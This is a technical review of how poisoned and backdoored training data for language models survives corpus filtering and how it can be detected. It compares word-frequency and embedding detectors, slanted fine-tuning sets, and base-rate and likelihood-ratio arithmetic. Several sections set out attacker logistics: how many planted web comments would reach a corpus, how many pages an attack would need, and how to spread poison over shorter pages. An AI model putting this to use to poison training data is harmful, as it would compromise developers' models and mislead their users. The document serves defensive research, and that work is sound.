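The learned classifiers in this test often scored the poison higher than clean text. When the researchers applied DCLM-baseline's classifier without the rest of the pipeline, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's texts scored above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. If poison made up a tiny part of an English crawl, filtering with this classifier alone would increase the poison's share almost fourfold.

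The likely reason is that the classifier learned to recognize helpful explanations, and Poison Fountain's text imitates them. The classifier also accepted 89.7% of Iocaine's pages, which explain nothing. *DataComp-LM* describes it as a simple bigram classifier, which looks at words and pairs of neighboring words, so it may not detect that a page has no coherent sentences.

To build FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 score about 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a smaller classifier to imitate the scores. Poison Fountain's text averaged 1.21 on this classifier, slightly above the 1.14 for FineWeb pages. Both averages are far below the cutoff of 3, so a typical page from either set would not enter FineWeb-Edu. But the classifier clearly doesn't penalize false statements written in the style of a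 manual.

### Three published poison sets

There is no direct evidence that Poison Fountain's output harms models, so the researchers also tested three sets of poison from published attacks known to work, and compared each poisoned document with its clean original. In this table, a positive number means the poisoned version survived more often. The third column shows the result of applying the study's individual filters in sequence, and the last shows the range across the pipelines.

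| Poison set | Pairs | Individual filters (points) | Pipelines (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with a rare trigger word | 445 | −3.4 | 0.0 |
| TrojanPuzzle, poisoned code | 180 | 0.0 | −3.3 to 0.0 |
| SUDO, harmful chatbot answers | 2,000 | +4.6 | −5.9 to +6.4 |

All the differences are within 6.4 percentage points. The SUDO poison survived more often than the clean originals under at least one pipeline and less often under another. With 60 pairs per TrojanPuzzle variant, a difference of 3.3 points amounts to only two files.

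The film review result is weaker evidence than it seems. Reviews in this dataset are usually single sentences, while the Gopher rules require at least 50 words and C4 requires at least five sentences. The text pipelines therefore probably removed almost every review, poisoned or clean, which would make the difference zero regardless of the trigger. The 3.4-point drop under the individual filters came entirely from the perplexity filter, which fits the earlier finding that perplexity can detect rare trigger words.

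All these survival rates come from public pipelines. Large AI companies keep theirs secret and may use filters that work better. The researchers trained no models on the output of the three tools, so their results show what would get into a corpus but not how it would affect a model trained on that corpus.

### Planted comments

Graf and colleagues studied both survival and effects, for fluent comments on other people's web pages. Their overall estimate, that 0.13% of crawled pages would carry a planted comment into the final corpus, is the product of five steps:

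| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes a learned quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All five | 0.13% |

The last three filters together kept 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of the same pages with their original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. As a poison detector, these filters would have a true-positive rate of 94.5% and a false-positive rate of 92.8%. A filter for near-duplicate pages removed no additional pages.

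A comment's wording had little effect on whether it survived filtering. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. The filters evaluate the whole page, which would explain this result. One page passed with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia.

The estimate doesn't account for whether a site would accept the comment. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment software, 84,429 (23%) had a form that didn't require an account. That is far more than the roughly 6,300 pages an attacker would need for 250 poisoned documents, but spam filters and moderators would presumably delete many of the comments before a crawler arrived. Graf and colleagues tested only one filtering pipeline, and others might keep more or fewer of the pages.

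To measure the effect on models, the researchers trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that included arguments for one brand over another. They then checked which of two statements, identical except for the brand they favored, each model assigned a higher probability. A clean 1.3-billion-parameter model assigned a higher probability to the statement favoring the attacker's brand 52.5% of the time. When poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, this rose to 63.7%.

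Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the effect. Afterwards, the poisoned model preferred the attacker's brand 53.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the clean model. This poison was formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily find. Poison without speaker labels, which looks more like an ordinary comment, had about the same effect before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it had no effect on the largest model, even at 0.1% of the training tokens.

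Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues also tested this step, which is not part of the four pipelines. They planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What they looked for afterwards | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
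| Random Unicode after a trigger | the trigger and the garbled characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | the exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | the trigger | 6.7% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | the harmful content | 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better | the claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed almost all of the random characters, which surface features can also detect, but kept about two thirds of the fluent claims, which surface features mostly miss. It also removed most of the triggers while leaving most of the harmful answers, which carries the same risk as stripping invisible triggers.

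## Poison whose wording resembles clean data

Corpus filters check each document separately, but some poison is noticeable only across many documents. A strange word in one document could be a surname or a typo. If the same word occurs in 500 documents of a new dataset and in none of a trusted one, a developer has reason to investigate it.

This kind of check compares a suspected dataset with a reference dataset that the developer believes is clean. *SAGE* (2026) points out that a large clean set is expensive to obtain. The reference must also come from a source the attacker couldn't reach, because the comparison can't detect poison that is equally common in both datasets. Most tests of this method use fine-tuning datasets, which are small enough for a developer to assemble a suitable reference.

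### Word-frequency ratios

The simplest comparison looks for words that are much more common in the suspected dataset than in the reference. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, give each word w the ratio

ratio(w) = f(w, suspected) / ( f(w, reference) + 1/N )

where f is the share of a dataset's words that are w, and N is the size of the reference, taken here as its number of words. The term 1/N prevents division by zero when a word never occurs in the reference. The filter removes every document that contains a word whose ratio exceeds a threshold.

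Suppose the suspected dataset has 100,000 words and the reference has 1,000,000:

| Word | Count in suspected data | Count in reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up trigger word | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| A rare surname | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| "museum" | 20 | 150 | 1.3 |

A threshold of 100 removes only the documents with the trigger, while a threshold of 20 also removes the clean documents with the surname.

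The researchers calibrate the threshold on a second clean dataset. They compute its ratios against the reference and try thresholds starting at 1 and rising by 10% each time (1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on). They keep the lowest threshold at which the filter flags at most 5% of the calibration documents. Their reference is Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, and their calibration set is Dolly, a similar collection. The false-positive rate is at most 5% on Dolly, but it can be very different on other clean data.

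The filter splits text at spaces, so it would need a different way to find words in Chinese or Japanese. It also treats code symbols and formatting marks as words if they have spaces around them.

### Detection rates for triggers

Word-frequency filtering works very well on rare trigger words. In a published backdoor dataset with the trigger "BadMagick", the filter caught every sample with the trigger and flagged no clean ones. It used Alpaca as the reference, so the defender needed no knowledge of the attack. This is the easiest case, because the trigger is an invented word that appears in every poisoned sample. A trigger made of common words would have a much lower frequency ratio.

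The researchers also tested the filter on two datasets in which the poison works through the subject of the text. They used a clean version of the same dataset as the reference, which gave the filter an unrealistic advantage. It caught 100% of a set that trains a model to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler but 0% of a set about Israeli dishes, with no false positives on either. A language model given a description of how the attacks worked caught every poisoned example in both sets, with almost no false positives.

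*Phantom Transfer* doesn't explain why word frequency failed on the dishes, but it mentions that the researchers used rules based on answer tags and dates to separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones. A tag that occurs only in poisoned samples would have a huge ratio, while a date made of common words and numbers might not, but this is a guess.

When the training data has labels, a developer can find triggers without a clean reference. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, tested this on datasets for text classifiers, such as film reviews labeled positive or negative. For each word and label they computed

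z = (q − p) / √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of all examples with that label, n is the number of examples that contain the word, and q is the share of those n examples with the label. Suppose half of all reviews are negative. A trigger that occurs in 10,000 reviews, all labeled negative, has a z of 100. The ordinary word "dull", in 400 reviews of which 85% are negative, has a z of 14.

He and colleagues poisoned 20% of each of four datasets and removed the examples that contained words with extreme scores. The table shows the range of results:

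| Trigger | Poison missed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0% | 0–3.6% |
| An inserted sentence | 0% | 0.3–24.6% |
| A particular sentence structure | 0.5–25.9% | 1.1–26.5% |

These rates depend on the large amount of poison. If only 25 reviews contained the trigger, its z would be 5, well below that of "dull". The method also has no obvious equivalent for web pages or chatbot answers, which don't come with a small set of labels.

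### Distances between embeddings

Word frequency can miss a group of documents that share a subject but use different words for it. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts, can help find such a group because texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

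Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, in *Insider Training*, an earlier study from the research program LASR Labs, score each document by

Δ = s(suspected) − s(reference)

Here s is the document's similarity to its k-th nearest neighbor in each dataset, and k is 3% of that dataset's size, so k is 15 in a suspected set of 500 prompts. Suppose a prompt about turkeys has a similarity of 0.60 to its 15th nearest neighbor in that set, but only 0.35 to the corresponding neighbor in the reference. Its Δ is 0.25, which suggests that it belongs to a cluster that the reference lacks. A prompt about converting units might have similarities of 0.40 and 0.42, which give a Δ of −0.02.

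The choice of k limits the method to detecting attacks that make up a sizable share of the data. If 5 of the 500 prompts are poisoned, each one's 15th nearest neighbor must be clean, so the cluster of five hardly affects the score. At the same ratio, k would be 30 million in a corpus of a billion documents, and 250 poisoned documents would not stand out. A smaller k would help, but clean documents about obscure hobbies would then form clusters too.

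*Insider Training* tested both comparisons on five datasets meant to make a model favor turkeys or the United Kingdom. Two consist entirely of subtly slanted answers. The other three are sets of 500 prompts for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good answers. The attacker replaced some of these prompts with ones that invite the model to discuss the favored subject, and also tampered with the rewards. The thresholds were set to target false-positive rates of 5% for word frequency and 1% for embeddings.

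| Dataset | Share poisoned | Word frequency: poison flagged | Word frequency: clean flagged | Embeddings: poison flagged | Embeddings: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkeys, slanted answers | 100% | 2% | n/a | 16% | n/a |
| UK, slanted answers | 100% | 6% | n/a | 7% | n/a |
| Turkeys, custom prompts | 25% | 32% | 1% | 68% | 1% |
| UK, custom prompts | 25% | 11% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| UK, prompts taken from Alpaca | 50% | 6% | 3% | 11% | 0% |

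The best result is for the custom turkey prompts, where embeddings caught about 85 of the 125 poisoned prompts and wrongly flagged around four of the 375 clean ones. Only 0.1% of Alpaca's examples mention turkeys, while 2.2% mention the United Kingdom. Prompts about Britain are also less likely to form a tight cluster because they are more varied. For example, one asks for the best brand of shortbread and another is about attending evensong in a country church.

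An unusual subject isn't evidence of poisoning, however. The researchers ran the same filters on a clean dataset of harmful requests, of the kind that developers use to teach models to refuse:

| Intended false-positive rate | Word frequency | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 11.2% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 77.6% | 13.6% |

With the loosest threshold, the word-frequency test flagged more than three quarters of a clean dataset, probably because lowering the threshold made it flag a word or two that most such requests contain. As with symbol counts, the developer needs a reference dataset of the same kind as the suspected data, and one may not exist if the suspected data has a new purpose.

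Embeddings can also help after someone has noticed an attack. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) added 50 poisoned examples to a film-review dataset, for a total of 6,970 examples to inspect. The poison taught a classifier to label text as positive whenever it contained a certain phrase, such as the title of a James Bond film. None of the poisoned examples contained the phrase, so searching for it would not have found them.

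Wallace and colleagues ranked the examples by how close their embeddings were to those of test sentences that did contain the trigger phrase. The top 1,555 examples included 42 of the 50 poisoned ones, whereas a random 1,555 would include about 11. When the examples were ranked by perplexity instead, the top 622 included 18. But the embedding method requires the defender to know the trigger phrase and to have trained a model on the poisoned data, so it can't screen a dataset before training.

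### Data with a concealed slant

The main experiment in *Phantom Transfer* uses data that teaches a model to favor Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers had a language model write short answers to ordinary questions while favoring one of these subjects, then removed the answers that revealed this preference. In the pro-UK set, for example, a request to explain what an API is gets the answer "A software intermediary."

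The defenders used word frequency and a language-model judge, each in a basic and an informed version. The basic word-frequency filter used Alpaca as its reference, and the informed one used a clean version of the suspected data. The basic judge first read up to 1,000 samples to identify suspicious themes, then removed the samples that matched. The informed judge received a full description of the attack, including the favored subject. This table shows the percentage of samples that each filter flagged:

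| Data | Word frequency, basic | Word frequency, informed | Judge, basic | Judge, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Catholicism | 4.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Pro-Reagan | 4.3% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Pro-Stalin | 4.2% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Pro-UK | 5.1% | 5.4% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Clean | 3.6% | n/a | 7.8% | n/a |

No filter caught more than 6% of the slanted data. The word-frequency filter flagged it only slightly more often than clean data, and the basic judge flagged clean data at least six times as often as it flagged any of the slanted sets. The judge chose its themes separately for each dataset, so it may have used different criteria for each.

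The flagged samples suggest that the filters mostly responded to something other than the slant. Many of the samples flagged by the word-frequency filter in the pro-Catholicism set were computer code or had bold headings. The basic judge flagged random passwords and the digits of a credit card number. The informed judge found some traces of the slant, such as "Tea. Rain." given as two examples of a liquid in the pro-UK set. Its detection rate was low partly because the researchers had already used a similar judge to remove the obvious cases when they made the data.

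Filtering barely reduced the effect on models. The researchers fine-tuned four models on each filtered dataset and asked them questions such as which country was their favorite. The models named the favored subject 56% of the time on average after random removal of 10% of the data, and 48% to 53% of the time after the four filters. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

Four methods based on embeddings did no better. *Phantom Transfer* doesn't give their detection rates, only the behavior of a GPT-4.1 Mini model trained on the samples they left. The model named the favored subject 30% to 82% of the time, depending on the method and the subject, compared with 36% to 78% after random removal. The test was hard for these methods because they look for outliers or separate clusters within a dataset, and every sample was poisoned.

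Perplexity is unlikely to help detect slanted answers either. As in the BenchDoor attack, the biased answers in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) were more predictable than benign ones, with an average perplexity of 7.8 compared with 14.1.

These results come from fine-tuning sets that contained only poisoned samples. The attack depended on the share of poisoned samples, whereas the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues depended on their number. Mixing in clean data weakened the attack, so a few hundred slanted samples in a large fine-tuning set would probably have little effect.

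### Poison in crowdsourced data

Some poison is also hard to find when it is a small part of the dataset. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied fine-tuning data that users contribute. The attacker's examples are ordinary mathematics text with nothing harmful or garbled, but they make the fine-tuned model more likely to reveal questions that other users submitted.

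The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones and tried to find the poisoned ones with three anomaly detectors, which learn what normal text looks like and score how far each example departs from it. They ran each detector on the instructions alone, the responses alone and the two together, flagging 2% of the examples each time. As a tenth test, they had a language model judge each example's quality and safety.

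In five of the ten settings, the detectors found no poison. The best result came from CVDD, applied to the responses, with a true-positive rate of 38.8% and a precision of 36.9%. DATE, applied to the instructions, had a true-positive rate of 40% but a precision of only 2%. The researchers removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, and DATE's figures would be consistent with it finding two poisoned instructions when only five distinct ones remained.

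The language-model judge had a true-positive rate of 4.1% and a precision of 1.7%. It must therefore have flagged nearly 5% of the benign examples, so it did no better than chance.

Furukawa and Oprea conclude that filtering is largely ineffective, which is fair if the goal is to remove all the poison. But CVDD's precision was more than 18 times the roughly 2% expected from flagging 2% of the examples at random, and it flagged only about 1.3% of the benign examples. A developer who reviewed roughly 100 flagged responses would find nearly 40 poisoned ones, which would probably be enough to reveal the attack and help the developer find the rest.

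### Length, entropy and non-ASCII share

None of these studies tested document length, character entropy or non-ASCII share. These features could catch poison that word-based filters miss, even though they use less information. For example, a word-frequency filter ignores length, so it would miss poison that used ordinary words but was always twice as long as clean text.

*Phantom Transfer* provides better evidence that surface features would be of little use in detecting its slanted data. It trained a classifier on labeled samples of the clean data and all four slanted sets. The classifier could have learned to use length or unusual characters if these differed much between the sets, but it identified the right set only 30% to 40% of the time (the paper gives both figures), compared with 20% for guessing. The pro-Stalin data was the easiest to recognize, and filtering with the classifier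 stopped that attack but not the other three.

In another test, a different model paraphrased every answer, and models trained on the paraphrases still named the favored subject 36% of the time on average. Most of the slant's effect therefore doesn't depend on the exact characters, although the original answers could contain some incidental trace.

The slanted training answers may have been somewhat shorter than the clean ones in some of the datasets, but the evidence is weak. Models tend to match the length of the answers they train on. Gemma-3's answers averaged 33 characters after training on slanted data and 42 after training on clean data, and OLMo-2's averaged 27 and 36. GPT-4.1's averages were nearly the same, at 33 and 32. A difference of this size would be hard to use on individual samples, because the answers range from a single number to a whole computer program.

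Character features are also very noisy on such short text. One answer in the pro-UK set is "59°", the correct conversion of 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. One of its three characters is outside ASCII, so its non-ASCII share is 33%, about twice that of the gibberish example discussed earlier. Its character entropy is 1.58 bits, far below the normal range for prose. The same answer in the clean set would have the same values.

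Surface features might well work on the crowdsourced data, however, because the poisoned responses are mathematics questions, while the benign ones are usually worked solutions. Solutions tend to be longer and contain more equations, so response length or the share of symbols could separate the two. This difference may also be why CVDD did best on the responses. Furukawa and Oprea did not test either feature, and an attacker who knew about such a filter could try to make poisoned responses look more like solutions.

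## Thresholds and combined features when poison is rare

The crowdsourced dataset in the last example had about 50 clean examples for each poisoned one. A pretraining corpus could have a million clean documents for each poisoned one. At that ratio, even a very good detector would raise mostly false alarms.

### One document in a million

The largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used had 260 billion tokens. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per document, that is 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. Suppose a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which is better than most of the detectors described so far. It would produce these counts:

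| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Clean | 2.6 million | 257.4 million | 260 million |

The precision is about 0.009%, or one poisoned document for every 11,600 flagged. Catching all 250 poisoned documents instead of 225 would raise it only to 0.010%, so precision depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. True and false alarms would be equally common if that rate were 225 in 260 million, or about one in 1.2 million.

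Security researchers have long known about this problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, recounts Stefan Axelsson's argument from 2000 that a program for detecting network intrusions needs a very low false-positive rate to be useful, because intrusions are rare. The data-mining detectors of that time failed because none could get their false-positive rate below about one in 1,000. The corpus example requires a rate more than 1,000 times lower than that.

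*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives figures for a related task, deciding whether a given document was in a model's training data. The test had an AUROC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8% of the training documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its precision would be 79% if half of the candidates were training documents, 17% if 5% were, and 0.8% if 0.2% were. The share of poison in the example corpus is about 2,000 times smaller than 0.2%.

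A very low false-positive rate is also hard to measure. If a test on n clean documents produces no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Most of the clean sets in *Anti-AI in the Wild* have around 2,000 documents. A test with no false alarms on a set that size can't rule out a rate of 0.15%, which would mean 390,000 false alarms in the example corpus. To show that the rate is below one in 1.2 million, a researcher would need about 3.5 million clean documents with no false alarms.

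### Review or removal

Human review of the flagged documents is impractical. At 30 seconds each, 2.6 million documents would take about 11 person-years to review, and a reviewer would find a poisoned one about once every 96 hours of work. If the same detector were run on a corpus of 26 trillion tokens, reviewing the flagged documents would take over 1,000 person-years.

Review becomes possible when false alarms are much rarer. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages for certain phrases and found 27,860 matches, of which 12,075 were real prompt injections, a precision of 43%. Two reviewers could check all the matches because they grouped those with the same wording and surroundings and judged many groups as a whole. But the search relied on known phrases, which a developer looking for poison usually doesn't have.

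A language model could check the flagged documents a second time. They contain about 2.6 billion tokens, 1% of the corpus, so the cost is manageable. But even if the model caught every poisoned document, false alarms would again outnumber true ones if it wrongly flagged more than about one in 11,600 of the clean documents it checked. On GitHub, only 43 of the 13,141 items that remained after checks by two language models were attacks.

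Automatic removal doesn't require high precision. The developer deletes everything the detector flags, without checking which documents are poisoned, and loses 1% of the clean data. Ordinary filtering already removes far more. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the full DCLM-baseline pipeline keeps 2.1% of its starting data, so removing 1% of the remainder would leave 2.08%.

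Some direct evidence suggests that a much larger loss of data can be harmless. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers used a deliberately broad word filter to remove text about AI. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with random documents from the rest of the corpus. The resulting models had comparable scores on tests of general ability. The researchers still consider such a crude filter unsuitable for commercial training runs.

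A standard rule from decision theory, which Kumar and Sahaym apply to filters for retrieved documents, makes the trade-off precise. Let ρ be the cost of missing a poisoned document divided by the cost of removing a clean one. The developer should remove a document if the probability that it is poisoned is at least

1 / (1 + ρ)

For the flagged documents, that probability is about one in 11,600, so removing them is worthwhile if missing one poisoned document is at least 11,600 times as bad as losing one clean one. That isn't an extreme requirement, since one page out of 260 million is worth very little. But the rule assumes that each missed document does the same harm, whereas a backdoor may need a minimum number of documents to work.

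Removing a whole document wastes more clean text when the poison is a short passage in a long page. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which is about removing medical knowledge from a model, points out that filtering whole documents discards many harmless tokens to remove a few unwanted ones. A detector that scores windows of text could remove only the suspicious passage, but, as with stripping invisible triggers, this might leave the payload in the data.

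### Whether 25 documents are too few

The example detector misses 25 poisoned documents, but published results suggest that 25 are too few to make the trigger work. Souly and colleagues did not train any model from scratch with fewer than 100, but the trigger did not work with 100 at any model size. In the training curves that Anthropic published for runs with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger began to work only after the model had seen roughly 100 to 250 of them.

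This applies only to the gibberish backdoor. *The 'Sure' Trap* notes that tens of poisoned samples could be enough in early backdoor research, which predates modern chatbots. No experiment has established a number of poisoned samples that is safe for every behavior.

The 90% rate might also be an average over several kinds of poison. A detector that catches every example of nine kinds and none of the tenth has a true-positive rate of 90% on an equal mix of all ten. If an attacker used only the tenth kind, the detector would miss all 250 documents.

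Attackers can also make up for a filter by planting more poison. If the filter removes 90% of it, they must try ten times as many pages. Based on estimates by Graf and colleagues, that would mean 1.9 million pages instead of about 190,000, or 63,000 instead of 6,300 if the attacker targets only pages with comments. Graf and colleagues found more than 84,000 pages with open comment forms, so the 63,000-page attack might still be feasible if enough sites accepted the comments.

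Anthropic also points out that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into the corpus could make that page bigger. A limit on document length might catch a page with the contents of 250 poisoned documents, but the attacker could spread the text over several shorter pages.

A larger attack is easier to discover. If 0.1% of the example corpus were poisoned, as in the successful command-line attack by Hu and colleagues, it would contain 260,000 poisoned documents. The same detector would catch 234,000 of them with a precision of 8.3%, so someone who read 100 flagged documents would probably find about eight poisoned ones. The 26,000 it missed might still be enough for a backdoor, so a small review could be more valuable here than automatic removal.

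When an attack depends on the share of poison in the data, counting the documents left after filtering doesn't help. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 slanted samples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. If a dataset is entirely poisoned, as in their main experiment, a filter that removes 90% of it leaves a smaller dataset that is still entirely poisoned.

Even when the data is mixed, the filter has to remove a much larger fraction of the poison than of the clean text. If it removes the same fraction of both, the share of poison doesn't change. The filters that Draganov and colleagues tested on slanted data removed nearly the same fraction of both.

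### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Combining features is one way to lower the false-positive rate. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of poisoned documents divided by the number of clean ones. When a detector flags a document,

odds after = odds before × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It is 90 for the example detector, which raises the odds from one in 1.04 million to one in 11,600.

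If two features are independent among clean documents and also among poisoned ones, their likelihood ratios multiply. Independent means that a flag from one feature doesn't make a flag from the other more likely. Suppose each feature flags 60% of the poison and 3% of the clean text, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. If both flag a document, the combined ratio is 20 × 20 = 400, and the odds that the document is poisoned rise to one in 2,600.

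The developer can also require only one of the two flags, or use more features:

| Rule | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Clean per poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 150 | 7.8 million | 52,000 |
| Either of two | 210 | 15.4 million | 73,000 |
| Both of two | 90 | 234,000 | 2,600 |
| All of five | 19 | 6 | 0.3 |

If a document had to trigger five independent features to raise an alarm, most alarms would be correct, but only 19 of the 250 poisoned documents would be flagged. That might be enough to reveal an attack, and the developer could then search for similar documents. Removing only those 19 would leave 231, which is probably still enough to create the backdoor.

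A better method combines the evidence from every feature, including those that don't raise a flag. In this example, the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.97, or about 0.41. A document with four flags out of five has a combined ratio of 20⁴ × 0.41, or about 66,000, so it is still far more suspicious than a typical page. Programs usually add the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios, which gives the same ranking.

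The same arithmetic corrects the output of a trained classifier. A classifier trained on equal numbers of poisoned and clean documents starts from odds of one to one. If it gives a document a 99.99% probability of being poisoned, the likelihood ratio is 9,999. In the example corpus, the real odds that the document is poisoned are then about one in 104.

### Correlated features

Surface features are rarely independent. Random tokens from many scripts raise character entropy, non-ASCII share and perplexity together, and so does an unusual mixture of scripts on a clean page. A second flag therefore adds little information to the first.

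Suppose the second of the two features with ratios of 20 flags 50% of the clean documents that the first has flagged, instead of 3%, and 80% of the poisoned ones. Its additional likelihood ratio is then only 80/50, or 1.6. The combined ratio is 32, not 400, and the odds are one in 32,500.

In the study of training documents, adding a second score, Min-K%, which is based on the least predictable tokens in a text, raised the AUROC from 0.767 to 0.816. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of training documents caught rose only from 3.8% to 5.0%.

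Features are more likely to be independent if they depend on different kinds of information, such as a page's text and its source. *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends using public posts that name sites serving poison, because this evidence doesn't depend on what the text looks like. Such posts led the researchers to three sites whose poison or tarpit pages Common Crawl had stored. But no post named the two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which supplied 88.5% of the tool-generated documents the researchers found in the crawl. Kumar and Sahaym's classifier also uses the source, multiplying the odds by a factor between 0.25 and 20 depending on the source's record. However, each document's source in their test revealed whether it was poisoned, so the test doesn't show how much such a factor would help in practice.

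### Classifiers that learn the wrong difference

Instead of calculating these ratios, a developer could train a classifier on known poison and clean text. It would account for many correlations automatically, but it would also use any difference between the two sets, including differences that have nothing to do with poisoning.

Document length is a common example in research on retrieval poisoning. *When Context Bites* (2026) describes D-SCAN, a detector that uses a model's attention (how strongly it draws on each part of its input). Kumar and Sahaym found that the poisoned passages in that study's benchmark had 119 to 162 words, while the clean ones all had 100. Word count alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.999, so good results on this benchmark are weak evidence that the detector recognizes poison.

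Kumar and Sahaym found the same problem in their own classifier. On medical documents, where the poison was always shorter than typical clean text, it detected every poisoned document. When they padded the poison to normal length with shuffled words from clean text, the classifier missed 98.6% of the poisoned documents, although its AUROC was still 0.953. With a new threshold that allowed 5% false positives, it would have missed only 32.1%, so much of the drop in detection came from a threshold that no longer fitted the scores.

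After retraining without document length as an input, the classifier missed only about 3% of the padded poison. It could still use the user's question, which every poisoned document contained. When both the length and question clues were removed, the full classifier did no better than chance.

The same feature can also indicate poison in one dataset and clean text in another. In the financial documents, the poison tended to be longer than the clean text, so a classifier trained on the medical set to flag short documents would have tended to flag clean ones.

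The usual remedy is to make the clean set resemble the poisoned set in everything except the poison:

| What to match | What the classifier might learn otherwise | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | poison is short, or long | score passages of equal length |
| Language | poison contains foreign text | use the same mix of languages in both sets |
| Source | poison comes from certain sites or file types | pair each poisoned document with its clean original |
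| Generator | poison is machine-written | have the same model write harmless documents of the same kind |

Padding is a poor way to match length if the classifier uses perplexity, because the padding itself changes the perplexity. In the medical test, a GPT-2 perplexity threshold missed 36.1% of the poison padded with ordinary clean prose but none of the poison padded with shuffled words. Cutting both sets into windows of equal length avoids this problem.

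Matching can also remove a useful signal. If an attacker writes unusually long documents, length would help find them. But the attacker can easily change the length, so a developer should at least know how well the classifier works without length as a feature. A simple check is to report the AUROC of each feature alone next to that of the full classifier.

Researchers also need to test detectors on data that differs from the training data. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trains detectors of machine-written text on each of two datasets and tests them on both. Researchers could likewise test a poison detector on a generator or a kind of attack left out of its training.

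### Thresholds for each language and source

Even a classifier trained with good controls can have very different false-positive rates on different parts of a corpus. Suppose 10% of the example corpus is Hindi and the rest is English. One threshold might flag 0.1% of the English documents and 9.1% of the Hindi ones. The overall rate is still 1%, but about 2.4 million of the 2.6 million false alarms are Hindi. Automatically removing the flagged documents would discard almost a tenth of the Hindi data, which could be a serious loss for that language.

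Calibration by group prevents this by setting each language's threshold from clean text in that language. The same method works for sources such as forums, code repositories and scientific papers. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), a study of retrieval poisoning, gives one reason to separate sources. Words such as "bypass", "injection" and "exfiltration" are rare in general text but common in writing about computer security.

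How often a filter wrongly flags clean documents can depend heavily on their source. Kumar and Sahaym found that TrustRAG, a filter with fixed thresholds for the similarity between documents, flagged 1.4% of the clean medical documents and 66.5% of the clean financial ones.

Setting a separate threshold for each collection doesn't guarantee the intended false-positive rate either. Another filter, DRS, had its thresholds set this way for a rate of 1%, but its actual rate was 3.5% on medical text, 9.4% on financial text, 12.8% on legal text and 15.4% on general text. The clean samples used to set those thresholds came from only 20 questions per collection, which probably explains part of the error.

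Sample size limits how finely a developer can divide the corpus. If a language has 100,000 clean documents, that is enough to set a threshold for a rate of 1%, but not for one in 1.2 million. For such low rates, the developer would have to combine similar languages or sources.

Small groups have another weakness if the developer sets thresholds on the suspected corpus. Suppose an attacker puts all 250 poisoned documents into a language with 10,000 documents, and the poisoned ones get the 250 highest scores. A rule that removes the top 1% would delete 100 of them and leave 150, even though the feature separates poison from clean text perfectly. This is another reason to set thresholds on a clean sample that the attacker couldn't have altered, such as an older crawl.

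### Classifiers that combine surface features

A limited search of arXiv found no classifier that detects poisoned training data by combining length, character entropy, non-ASCII share and signs of hidden content. The closest designs are for other tasks.

*PDFInspect*, by Sharmila and Tiwari, uses the most similar features. Its 170 inputs include character entropy, word counts, counts of digits and non-ASCII characters, and flags for embedded scripts and files. The dataset has 128,876 malicious PDFs from malware collections and 133,237 harmless ones, such as government publications, academic papers and e-books. A classifier could learn to tell research papers from other files, so good results on this dataset might not carry over to harmless files from other sources.

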